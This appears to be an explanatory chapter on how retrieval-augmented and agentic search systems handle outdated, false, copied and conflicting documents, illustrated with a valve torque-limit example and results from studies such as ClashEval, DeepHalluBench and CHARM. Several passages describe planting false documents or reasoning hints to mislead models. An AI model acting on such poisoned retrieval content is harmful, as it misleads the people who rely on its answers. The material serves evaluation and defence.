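For the technician with a manual on the shelf, $D$ is a few minutes of reading. If a wrong torque limit is ten times as bad, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. In the invented example, it would answer only the 40 questions with sufficient context and high confidence. During a resuscitation there is no time to look anything up, and giving no answer might do half as much harm as giving a wrong one. The threshold would then drop to 50%, and the system should answer 80 of the 100 questions, even though 16 of those answers would be wrong.

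## False, outdated and conflicting documents

A model that abstains at the right times will still give wrong answers if its documents are wrong. The first premise of the case for retrieval was that the documents hold the correct, current answer. The four situations below test this premise, using invented figures for the valve.

| Situation | What the model has | Faithful answer | What would settle the matter |
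|---|---|---|---|
| A superseded revision | Revision 3 only: 45 N·m | 45 N·m | Revision 4 |
| An error in the source | Revision 4, with 35 misprinted as 53 | 53 N·m | A correction notice or a separate source |
| Two authorities that disagree | Revision 4: 35 N·m. The plant's own standard: 32 N·m | Either | A rule on which document governs |
| A passage that contradicts training | Revision 4: 35 N·m. The model's weights favour 40 | 35 N·m | Evidence about which is right (here, the passage) |

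In the first two rows, the faithful answer is wrong, but a faithfulness check passes it because the passage supports it. Putting both revisions in the prompt doesn't fix this, because a check that accepts support from any one passage will pass both 45 and 35.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three standard kinds of conflict: between a passage and the model's memory (what training stored in its weights), between two passages, and within memory, where the model answers the same question differently depending on its wording. An outdated page from a plant's own manual may cause none of these if it is the only passage retrieved, because nothing in the model's memory contradicts it.

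### When a passage contradicts the model's memory

A model's weights make some answers more likely than others before it reads any passage. A passage raises the probability of the answer it contains, and the model's output depends on which influence is stronger. Researchers have traced part of this process to attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Some heads mostly pass on the passage's answer, while others mostly pass on the answer stored in the weights. But *Memory vs. Context?* cites evidence that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not reliably control which answer the model gives.

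*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how readily models accept a false passage. The researchers collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, sports records, years, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. Six models answered the questions first without the documents, then with documents in which the researchers had altered the answer. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. They made slight, significant or comical changes to names and places, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

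The table covers the cases where the model's first answer was right and the document was wrong.

| Model | Adopted the false value | Kept its own answer | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% |

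When the document was right and their first answer was wrong, the models adopted the document's value 79% to 90% of the time. They could therefore tell correct documents from incorrect ones to some extent, and Claude Opus did this best.

Models followed altered documents less often when the change was large. For the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, the reference answer was 30 mg and GPT-4o's answer from memory was 20 mg. GPT-4o kept its answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but switched to 45 mg when the document gave that figure. Outdated limits, such as the one in revision 3, tend to be small errors like the last one.

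The model also followed the document less often when it was more confident in its first answer. Wu and colleagues measured this confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. GPT-4 also followed the document less when prompted to use its judgment than when prompted to adhere strictly to the document. Operators of safety-critical systems usually want strict adherence, which leaves the model less room to reject a false passage.

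Wu and colleagues also tried using confidence as a remedy. Their software compared the probabilities of the answers written with and without the document, adjusted for the fact that answers written with a document generally have higher probabilities, and kept the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also rejected correct documents more often. The rate of this error, as the study measured it, rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

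Newer models can be just as easy to mislead. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 trivia questions, mostly about creative works, each preceded by one false sentence. In a second test, the model answered first and received the false sentence in the next turn. In a third, on 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table gives the share of responses that followed the false sentence.

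| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

These rates include questions that the models could not answer anyway. GPT-5.5 got 62% right without the false sentence. But in a variant where the prompt restated its earlier answer, it followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time even on questions it had answered correctly. Jeripity Venkata's results come from a single-author preprint, and one bare sentence about a film director is very different from a page of a manual. The questions also differ too much from ClashEval's to show whether models have become more or less likely to accept false statements.

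Telling a model to rely on what it learned in training works only if it learned the relevant fact. It didn't learn the valve's torque limit, and if a clinical guideline has changed since training, the instruction may bring back the old recommendation. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages influenced models least on facts that change over time or that people dispute. A fact's changeability predicted this better than its popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found instead that popularity mattered and the frequency of edits did not, but that study tested facts such as a film's director, which rarely change. If the first result holds in medicine, models will be least likely to adopt updates to the recommendations that change most.

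### Asking the model to abstain

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, a controlled study from August 2026, tested whether instructing a model to abstain is a safer way to handle bad evidence. It paired the same 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, with different evidence, using five passages in each prompt. With full evidence, all five passages were known to be relevant to the answer, with repeats where a question had only one or two. With degraded evidence, three were relevant and two were distractors, which the search had ranked highly but which lacked the answer. With missing evidence, all five were distractors.

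To create misleading evidence, software replaced the answer in one good passage with a wrong answer of the same type and placed the passage among four distractors. In a passage about who sang a particular song, for example, it changed Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. The software could make a clean replacement for only 532 questions. The study used Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, without training them further.

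The table shows how often the models answered, averaged over the three models and two question sets.

| Approach | Evidence missing | Evidence misleading | Full evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Abstain if the context lacks enough information | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason about whether the context is enough, then decide | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Compare the answer with one from memory | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
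| Check the passages against an answer from memory | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Explicitly telling the models to abstain if the context lacked enough information almost eliminated answers when evidence was missing. When the evidence was misleading, the models still answered 41.6% of the time. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted value and only 3% were right. A misleading passage does contain enough information to answer, so a model can follow the instruction and still give the planted answer.

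The last two approaches ran the model a second time without passages and used that answer as a comparison. They caught more of the false passages but discarded many good answers. The first abstained on half of the questions that the model had answered correctly with full evidence. Both also depend on what the model remembers, so they don't help when it remembers nothing relevant, and they confirm the error when its memory agrees with the false passage.

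The study did not test large models, so the 41.6% figure does not carry over to them. Among the small models it tested, the rate ranged from 43% to 74% on Natural Questions and from 14% to 28% on HotpotQA. The rate was probably lower on HotpotQA because a swapped name there often breaks the link between two facts, which makes the error easier to detect. A larger model has more information about singers and might detect that Anne Archer is wrong, but it has little advantage on a plant's own torque limits. An instruction to check for enough information would still not test whether that information is true, and Jeripity Venkata's results show that large commercial models also follow false statements, at least when the prompt does not mention abstaining.

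### Copies that look like confirmation

A second source adds little assurance if it copied the first. Suppose each of two documents has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, and the second copied the first with probability $c$. The chance that both are wrong is then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = c\,\varepsilon + (1-c)\,\varepsilon^2$$

If two independent documents are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time. That figure rises to 10% if the second is certainly a copy of the first, and to 5.5% if there is an even chance that it is. A copy also repeats the original's wrong number exactly, which seldom happens when the mistakes are independent.

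Machine-written websites can produce such copies quickly. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), the search-marketing specialist Lily Ray describes asking Perplexity for industry news and reading about a September 2025 "Perspective" update to Google's ranking algorithm that never happened. Perplexity's two cited sources were machine-written posts on marketing agencies' blogs, and Ray found the same story on several other sites. Her working theory is that one generated article includes a made-up detail, automated sites copy it, and search-based systems then find several sources that agree.

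Ray did not trace the copying, but she tested how little support a false story needs to be repeated. In January 2026 she published an invented report of another Google update on her own blog. The report said Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Google's AI Overviews repeated the story within 24 hours, although her site was the only one making the claim, on a subject with no competing pages. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but its answer included a note that it did not match Google's official announcements. People can also deliberately plant false documents for models to retrieve and repeat.

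Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of repetition when there is a competing source. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or organisation, and attributed each table to an invented source. They measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

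This order reversed when two tables contained a social media claim and one contained the government's version. All 13 models then favoured the social media claim. The average shift was 34 points when the two tables came from different users and 30 points when both came from the same user. When a single table named both users in its header, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's version. Repeating the text therefore had much more influence than increasing the number of sources behind it.

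The same thing could happen in a plant with no false websites involved. If a training slide, an old work order and a shift note all quote 45 N·m from revision 3, and revision 4 changes the limit, three or four passages will give the old limit and one will give the new one.

### Controlling versions

The simplest protection against an outdated manual is to remove it from the search index when its replacement arrives. However, many document stores keep old versions and rely on dates to distinguish them from current ones. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested date weighting on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Without it, the outdated page appeared in the top five results for 88% of questions and the current page for 87%. Favouring recent pages reduced the outdated page's share to 50%, but also reduced the current page's share to 70%.

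Ouyang and colleagues then gave the models a prompt containing the current passage, its date, the date of the question and an instruction to prefer the newest information. When the prompt also included two distracting passages, Llama-3.1-70B answered 93.0% of questions correctly and 4.3% wrongly. Adding one outdated passage lowered its correct answers to 80.8% and raised its wrong answers to 14.6%. Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers fell further, from 89.4% to 68.5%.

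Putting the newest passages first raised the larger model's accuracy to 88.0%. The same order was the worst of the three tested for Qwen-2.5-7B, which answered 40.8% of questions correctly, compared with 61.7% when the newest passages came last. An ordering chosen for one model may therefore not suit its replacement. These models date from 2024 and newer ones may handle dates better, but keeping outdated pages out of the prompt prevents those pages from misleading any model.

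*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) used version numbers as a strict filter. During indexing, a language model extracts each document's title and version from its opening pages. The system then groups each document's versions in order, compares consecutive versions and stores the differences. Another model call identifies which document and version a question concerns, and the system searches only the matching text.

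On 100 questions about software documentation, the system answered 90% correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG. On the 20 questions about the content of a particular version, the scores were 100% and 55%. Changes that no changelog mentioned were harder to find. The system got six out of ten, while ordinary RAG got at most one. The system also needs a capable model. With Llama 3 8B, its overall accuracy was 55%, only 8 points above ordinary RAG.

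The questions about particular versions named the version, but a technician asking for a torque limit probably won't. The system would then need a default, and the newest revision is not always the right one, since it might apply only to valves made after a certain date. Reliable version control therefore needs a record of what each document replaces, when it took effect and which equipment it covers. VersionRAG extracts only some of this information from the document text, and Huwiler and colleagues warn that irregular formatting or a version number that appears only in the file name can make it fail.

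### Ranking, cross-checking and showing disagreement

If revision 4 conflicts with the plant's own standard and both are current, resolving the conflict takes a ranking of authorities, which version control doesn't provide. Results from Schuster and colleagues suggest that the model should not be left to supply that ranking. When they told models to weigh credibility and ignore mere repetition, repetition had less effect but still often overrode the models' original preference between sources. Further training worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, it reduced the effect of repetition on Gemma-3-4B by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference. The training and tests used tables about fictional entities and a forced choice of answer, so the gain may not carry over to real manuals.

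A plant can avoid some of this uncertainty if its engineers decide which document governs each type of question and software applies their decision before the passages reach the model. But this also gives more authority to any misprint in the governing document, and catching it requires a separate source.

Adding more passages can weaken the influence of true documents as well as false ones. Wu and colleagues added four documents, chosen for their similarity to the question, to the one containing the altered or correct answer. GPT-4o's rate of adopting false values fell from 58% to 38%, but Claude Opus's rate of adopting correct values it had not known also fell, from 90% to 78%. Cross-checking instead requires a source with a separate origin that covers the same fact. Even then, a general table of torques by bolt size might expose a misprint of 350 for 35 but miss a misprint of 45, because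 both 35 and 45 could fall within its normal range.

If no rule settles the conflict, the system can show both values with their sources and dates and let the operator decide. Models do not reliably do this unprompted. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it less than 10% probability on average, even though nothing in the tables showed which value was right. Software could instead extract the figures for the same part and display any that differ. It would have to compare the conditions as well as the numbers, because 35 N·m for dry threads and 28 N·m for oiled ones do not conflict, and technicians would soon learn to ignore alarms if every such pair raised one.

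## How errors spread through agentic search

A single-pass system that retrieves revision 3 gives one wrong torque limit. An agent can also use that limit in other calculations. Suppose the technician asks for a full procedure for refitting the valve's cover. The agent finds revision 3, notes "limit 45 N·m", calculates that the first tightening pass should stop at half the limit, 22.5 N·m, and looks for a wrench that reaches 45 N·m. Each later step follows logically from the noted limit, but the whole procedure is wrong because that limit is wrong.

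### Propagated, independent and repeated errors

Error propagation occurs when later steps or the final answer are based on an earlier error. Several errors in a log do not prove that this happened. The agent might copy the wrong torque limit and separately pick the gasket for a neighbouring valve, which are independent errors. It might also repeat one error by reading the wrong column of the torque table for three valves in a row. The three wrong figures share a cause, but none of them depends on another.

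An investigator can tell these cases apart by correcting the earliest error and rerunning the remaining steps. With 35 N·m in its notes, the agent would calculate 17.5 N·m for the first pass, so the figure of 22.5 was a propagated error. Correcting the torque limit would not change the gasket, and correcting the first valve's figure would not change the other two.

*Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) defines a stricter form of propagation. One stage produces a factual error, the next receives it as valid context and produces output that fits that context but is false, and the error does not shrink from stage to stage. Such errors are hard to catch because each step is consistent with the one before it. A check that compared 22.5 N·m only with the agent's note would pass it, since 22.5 is half of 45.

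### A simple model of compounding

Suppose an agent takes $n$ steps, each step goes wrong with probability $e$ regardless of the others, and any error spoils the final answer. The chance of failure is then

$$P(\text{failure}) = 1 - (1-e)^n$$

With a 5% error rate per step, the chance of failure over eight steps is $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%. If the agent catches and fixes 60% of its errors at the step where they occur, the effective error rate falls to 2% per step and the chance of failure to 15%.

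Real errors often share a cause, which breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose one question in ten concerns equipment with badly scanned manuals. The agent makes an error on 32% of its steps for those questions and on 2% for the rest. The average error rate per step is still 5%, but only 23% of runs fail: 95% of those that use the bad scans and 15% of the others. A shared cause also makes errors harder to catch, because an agent that rereads a bad scan to check its work will probably repeat the mistake.

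The model also ignores repair by later searches. Let $r$ be the chance that a step corrects an error left over from earlier steps. The probability $w_t$ that the agent's working answer is wrong after step $t$ then changes as follows:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t(1-r) + (1-w_t)\,e$$

With an error rate of 5% and a repair rate of 30%, $w$ is about 14% after eight steps and stays near that level however long the search continues. Whether longer searches are riskier therefore depends on how often later steps correct earlier errors.

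Many errors never affect the answer. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, recorded every step that MiroThinker-30B, an open-weight model for research agents, took on four benchmarks. On GAIA, a set of multi-step questions, 72% of its steps contained an interaction error, such as using a search tool when it should have opened a page. The average run had 42 steps, so almost no run would have succeeded if every such error had led to a wrong answer, but the agent answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, only 25% of steps had an interaction error, but accuracy was 17%.

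The compounding formula shows how small error rates can add up. It can't predict how often a particular agent will fail without measurements of how its errors cluster, how often it repairs them and how many matter.

### Where searches go wrong

Yu and colleagues also looked for strategy errors. They read a sample of trajectories to define categories, and GPT-5 then applied them to the rest. They gave MiroThinker-30B and GPT-5-mini the same two tools, one for searching and one for opening pages. The table shows the combined results for the 403 tasks from the four benchmarks.

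| Fault | MiroThinker-30B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before it had enough evidence | 18 | 174 |
| Sent vague or badly aimed queries | 79 | 67 |
| Ignored useful evidence it had retrieved | 50 | 6 |
| Relied on search-result snippets without opening the page | 34 | 38 |
| Spent many steps on barely relevant pages | 26 | 5 |
| None of these | 198 | 113 |

With identical tools, GPT-5-mini mostly stopped too soon, while MiroThinker-30B kept going but often searched badly or overlooked what it had found. A safeguard that suits one model may therefore do little for the other.

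Stopping too soon makes an early error permanent, because no later search can correct it. In the valve example, the agent finds revision 3 and never looks for revision 4. But an early stop does not always produce a wrong answer. On XBench-DS, a set of questions that take several searches, GPT-5-mini stopped too soon on 75 of 100 tasks. It answered 41 of the 100 correctly, but GPT-5 found faults in all but 19 trajectories, so at least 22 correct answers came from trajectories with a fault.

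Query drift occurs when an agent's searches gradually move away from what the user needs. A search for "torque limit V2117" might return nothing because the tag lacks its hyphen. The agent might then try "valve bolt torque" and "bolt torque by size", which brings up a general table with a plausible figure. Each query is a reasonable response to the last result, but the agent is no longer looking for this valve's limit.

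*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) measured how much agents changed their queries while searching collections of documents. For a trajectory with $k$ queries, it averaged the distance between each query's vector and the next:

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\bigl(1 - \cos(q_i, q_{i+1})\bigr)$$

The median distance between queries was 0.38 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.10 for GPT-4.1 Nano, which barely changed its queries. Among questions that took more than one query, systems that changed their queries more tended to be more accurate. A large change can be a correction, so a large distance alone does not show that a search has gone wrong.

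*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) removed information from users' questions and measured the distance between each agent's first and last search queries. This distance grew significantly for all three agents only when the question was severely underspecified. Leaving out the user's preferences did not significantly affect it for any agent. The measure is limited because it compares queries with each other, not with what the user wanted to know.

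Agents can also get stuck repeating searches. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) found that they tend to alternate between rewriting a query substantially and resubmitting an earlier one. Resubmitting a query to an unchanged index normally returns the same results, so it repeats the error. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of 14.44 million search requests, suggests using such loops as a signal to change the search. After several small edits in a row, a controller could make the agent try a broader query or a different aspect of the question. Software can detect these loops from the search log alone, without the correct answer.

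The agent's notes carry errors from one step to the next. In the loop that Mishra and colleagues formalised, the model's conclusions go into the same working memory as the retrieved text. The note "limit 45 N·m" omits the header that identified the source page as revision 3. If the agent reads only the note at a later step, it cannot tell that the limit is out of date. Keeping the document's name, revision and a link with every figure would let the agent or an operator go back to the page.

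Agents can stray from the task when writing long reports. Yu and colleagues found that 51 of 100 reports from the open-deep-research framework, running on GPT-5, drifted from the user's constraints or requested format. They attribute this to the growing volume of retrieved text. Only seven reports from a second framework, step-deep-research, had this problem, but 80 contained material that the retrieved sources did not support.

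### Answering without opening the documents

Search tools often return short snippets, and the agent has to open a result to read the full passage. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) studied what happens when agents answer from the snippets alone. They took 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which require linking facts from several Wikipedia passages. They ran every question under four conditions, so they could compare the resulting 12,000 trajectories question by question.

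In the first three conditions, the agents used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning, and GPT-5-mini with medium reasoning. The fourth condition added a rule called Read-Gate to GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning. The software rejected any answer the agent gave before opening a passage and returned an instruction to read a promising result first. The rule did not change the model, the search engine or the amount of reasoning.

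| Question set | Runs that skipped reading | Correct in those runs | Gain when forced to read | Gain over all 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 215 | 58.1% | 14.9 points | 3.2 points |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 261 | 42.1% | 19.9 points | 5.3 points |
| MuSiQue | 617 | 22.5% | 14.9 points | 9.4 points |

The last two columns are consistent with each other. A gain of 14.9 points on 215 HotpotQA questions is about 32 more correct answers, or 3.2% of the 1,000 questions. Almost all of the overall improvement therefore came from runs in which the agent would otherwise have skipped reading.

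Extra text in the prompt does not fully explain the gain. In a control, the software pasted in the top-ranked passage whenever the agent tried to answer without reading. Accuracy fell by 0.1 points on HotpotQA and 7.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and rose by 3.9 on MuSiQue. Prompting the agent to read before answering made it skip reading less often but did not raise accuracy by the same amount. Roh and Han think choosing to open a passage makes the model use it better, but they do not consider this proven.

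The rule did not help GPT-5-mini with medium reasoning, which already opened documents more reliably. In tests on 100 questions from each set, accuracy did not change on HotpotQA and fell by 7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4 on MuSiQue. Only the fall on 2WikiMultiHopQA was statistically significant. The share of runs on that set that reached the ten-step limit rose from 15% to 35%, because forced reads used up steps that the agent needed. A team can find out whether its agent needs the rule by counting how often the agent answers without opening a document, which can be done without knowing the correct answers.

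Letting a model reason more can make it read less. When Roh and Han gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a budget of 1,024 tokens for hidden reasoning, it skipped reading more often on all three sets, by 5.7 to 42.6 percentage points, and gave 44 to 73 fewer correct answers per 1,000 questions.

Roh and Han also classified the 3,807 wrong answers in the main experiment. In about 47%, the only problem identified was that the agent had read too little. In about 21%, the agent had read at least one passage with relevant evidence and showed no sign of having read too little, but still answered wrongly. Another 11% to 13% showed both problems, depending on the software used to identify names in the text. The 21% is probably too low, because the MuSiQue data did not fully mark which passages held the evidence.

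These tests used small commercial models and Wikipedia, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a plant, but the same problem could easily occur there. A snippet reading "maximum torque 45 N·m" answers the technician's question without showing the revision number. The agent would see that number if it opened the page, but it would still have to work out that a later revision exists.

### DeepHalluBench

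In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) carried out a broader trajectory audit, checking the whole record of each run and not only the final report. They divided each record into atomic claims from the agent's notes and report, atomic actions from its plans, and the separate requirements in the user's question. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, scores four types of error. They call all four hallucinations, although only grounding errors fit the usual definition, which is a claim that the sources do not support.

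A grounding error is a fabricated or misattributed claim. Nothing the agent retrieved supports a fabricated claim. The cited source does not support a misattributed claim, but another retrieved source does. The score is the share of all claims with either fault:

$$H_G = \frac{|C_{\text{fabricated}}| + |C_{\text{misattributed}}|}{|C_{\text{total}}|}$$

An intent error is a failure to do what the user asked. The score adds the share of actions that misread the request to the share of requirements that the agent never acted on:

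$$H_I = \frac{|A_{\text{deviating}}|}{|A_{\text{total}}|} + \frac{|Q_{\text{neglected}}|}{|Q_{\text{total}}|}$$

A noise-induced error is a failure to use relevant evidence that the search found. The evaluation software groups similar passages and ranks the groups by relevance. Each ignored group $c$ incurs a penalty, and the score compares the total with an estimate of the worst possible total:

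$$P_c = \frac{S_c \times N_c}{R_c}, \qquad H_N = \frac{\sum_c P_c}{P_{\text{worst}}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the number of passages in the group, $R_c$ is the group's rank, and $N_c$ is the number of lower-ranked groups that the agent used. If an agent ignores a group of three passages ranked second while using four lower-ranked groups, the penalty is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6.

The propagation score is the share of actions that look plausible on their own but rely on an earlier hallucinated claim:

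$$H_P = \frac{|A_{\text{propagated}}|}{|A_{\text{total}}|}$$

The software checks a claim in the report by searching the documents cited for it, and a claim in the agent's notes by searching everything retrieved. It selects up to five excerpts of 15 sentences each. A small entailment model accepts the clear matches, and DeepSeek-V3.2 judges the rest. If the cited documents do not support a claim, the software searches the other retrieved documents to decide whether the claim is misattributed or fabricated. It also accepts unsupported notes that are reasonable inferences from claims it has already verified.

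To check an action, a language model receives the user's question, the earlier actions and the most relevant verified findings. It then decides whether the action deviates from the request or relies on a false claim.

The claim checker agreed with human labels on 95.2% of items in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and on 87.3% in SciFact-Open, which covers scientific claims. Two annotators tested the other parts of the audit on 20 trajectories with about 8,800 claims and actions. They found discrepancies in 71% of the units they reviewed in the first round and in 4% after two revisions of the prompts. The final figure may be too low, because the revisions seem to have used the same 20 trajectories.

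The benchmark contains 100 deliberately difficult tasks. Zhan and colleagues ran two open-source agents on 322 candidates from three existing benchmarks and kept the 25 tasks with the highest average error scores from each. They made the other 25 by changing a detail in answerable questions so that they had no correct answer. Half of the 100 tasks call for a report and half for a short answer. The error rates therefore apply to hard tasks and would overstate errors in ordinary use.

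The table shows the six deep research agents' scores as percentages. Grok's website does not show the agent's plans, so the researchers could not score its actions.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Noise score | Deviating actions | Neglected requirements | Propagated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 27.6 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 31.5 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
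| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 39.1 | 3.1 | 18.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 23.5 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | 48.1 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 9.9 | 2.2 | 28.5 | 0.9 |

The agents each fabricated or misattributed between 22% and 32% of their claims. Most also neglected requirements far more often than they acted against the request. A forgotten requirement leaves no faulty step in the log, so an auditor has to compare the log with the original question to notice the omission.

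On the 50 short-answer tasks, the researchers ran each agent twice and counted an answer as correct if either run got it right. Even so, OpenAI's agent, the best on the 25 answerable questions, got 28% of them right. Salesforce had the highest overall score, 40%, but earned it entirely by declining 80% of the questions that had no answer. It got none of the answerable questions right. Gemini never correctly declined a question.

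Zhan and colleagues also report an "anchor effect". Agents used far fewer passages from the later stages of a search than from the early ones. Noise scores tended to rise in the later stages even when the search returned more relevant documents. An agent that already has what it needs would also use fewer new passages, so the decline alone does not prove a fault. The rising noise scores are better evidence that agents overlook good material after forming an early view. In the valve example, the agent would retrieve revision 4 late in the run and keep the figure from revision 3.

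The researchers also found that agents prefer repeated information. Among the most relevant groups of passages, agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones. Part of this gap arises because the software counts a group as used if the agent used any passage in it, so a larger group has more chances to be counted. An agent with no preference and a 10% chance of using each passage would ignore 90% of single passages but only 66% of groups of four.

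### How much of the failure is propagation?

Zhan and colleagues describe error propagation as one of the main causes of failure and compare it to falling dominoes, but propagated actions make up only 0.2% to 1.8% of all actions in their results. The two findings differ because they rest on different counts.

The action measure counts only planned steps that rely on a false claim, so it misses a false claim that goes straight from the notes to the report. If an agent notes a false value of 45 N·m and then copies it into its answer, the propagation score is zero even though the answer is wrong. The measure also gives every action the same weight. The trajectories in the human audit had about 155 actions each, so a rate of 1% would be one or two actions per run, which could be harmless detours or could include one that ruins the result.

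The researchers based their claim about dominoes on a dependency graph, which also includes claims. Each node is an error. An arrow connects an earlier error to a later one if an entailment model classifies the first as implying the second, or if the action check found that an action relied on a false claim. They could build the graph only for Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce, because the other agents did not show enough of their intermediate work. For Gemini and OpenAI, over 57% of the errors that led to others fell in the first third of the trajectory.

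But the graph can count a repeated error as a propagated one, because entailment does not show that one error caused another. If an agent misreads the same table twice and notes "the limit is 45 N·m" both times, the first note entails the second. The graph would connect them even if the agent had reread the table and made the same mistake without using its first note.

The figure of 57% is also close to what chance would produce, because a source error must come before the error it leads to. If the arrows connected unrelated errors at random points in a trajectory, the earlier error would still fall in the first third $1 - (2/3)^2$, or 56%, of the time. The percentage describes when source errors occurred, not what share of errors spread.

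Zhan and colleagues came closer to establishing cause by asking a language model to find the earliest error responsible for each failed short-answer run. For most agents, this was often a fabricated claim in the intermediate notes. But the model inferred this from the log. A direct test would correct the claim, rerun the remaining steps several times and count how often the final answer changed. Without such a test, the audit shows that false claims often enter the notes and that some lead to later actions, but not what share of wrong answers propagation caused.

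Yu and colleagues suggest that poor handling of conflicting sources can trigger invented content in the final report. For step-deep-research, 23 of 100 reports mishandled conflicts, 80 contained invented content and 18 did both, which is about the number expected if the two faults were unrelated (0.23 × 0.80 = 18.4%). For open-deep-research, by contrast, goal drift and invented content occurred together in 20 reports, compared with about 13 expected by chance. One may have led to the other, or hard tasks may have caused both.

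### Detecting planted cascades

Mishra built a detector for propagated errors called CHARM, which caught 89.4% of them in his tests. This is one author's claim in a preprint. CHARM monitors an agent in three ways. It compares the output of each stage with the retrieved evidence, measures sudden changes of meaning between stages, and looks for confidence that rises without good reason. It combines the three scores, each between 0 and 1, as

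$$\hat p = 0.4\,a_{\text{evidence}} + 0.4\,a_{\text{meaning}} + 0.2\,a_{\text{confidence}}$$

and stops the agent if the total reaches 0.55.

The 89.4% comes from 1,500 trajectories in which Mishra planted an error. In some, he replaced the top search result with a false version written by GPT-4o. In others, he inserted a misleading hint into the agent's reasoning, added false passages to the document store, or deleted cautious words such as "possibly". The result therefore shows how well CHARM detects these planted errors, and errors that agents make on their own may be more subtle. For 200 of the trajectories, Mishra himself confirmed that the planted error had produced a detectable cascade, which favours a detector.

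An alarm counted as a success if it came no later than one stage after the planted error. As written, this rule would also count an alarm that came before the error. The comparison with other detectors is also hard to interpret. SelfCheckGPT scored 24.3%, but it examines only the final output, so it could not have met the same deadline for an error planted at the search stage. The two scores must therefore rest on different rules.

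CHARM also raised false alarms on 5.3% of trajectories without planted errors. (The paper reports 500 such trajectories, but the four groups it lists add up to 600.) If 5% of an agent's runs contained a cascade, CHARM would correctly flag 4.5% of all runs and wrongly flag 5.0%, so more than half of its alarms would be false. When similar but incorrect documents were mixed into the search results, detection fell to 84.1% and false alarms rose to 7.8%.

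In a pilot, Mishra applied CHARM to 50 HotpotQA runs that had failed without interference. It flagged 38, and manual inspection found signs of a cascade in 34 of those and independent errors in the other four. In the 12 unflagged runs, the agent went wrong only when it wrote its final answer. This suggests that propagation played a part in about two-thirds of the failures, but the sample is small, and Mishra did not test whether correcting the early errors would change the answers. Mishra acknowledges a similar gap in CHARM's estimate of how errors spread, which counts errors at neighbouring stages as propagation even if they occur together by chance.

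### When more searching repairs errors

The main reason to use an agent is that a later search can find what the first one missed. *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026) compared an agent with a single-pass system on the same 120 questions. The agent searched more than once on 68 of them and rewrote its query each time. On 18 questions, the document with the answer appeared only after the first round. The agent's composite score on those 18 averaged 0.54 higher than the single-pass system's.

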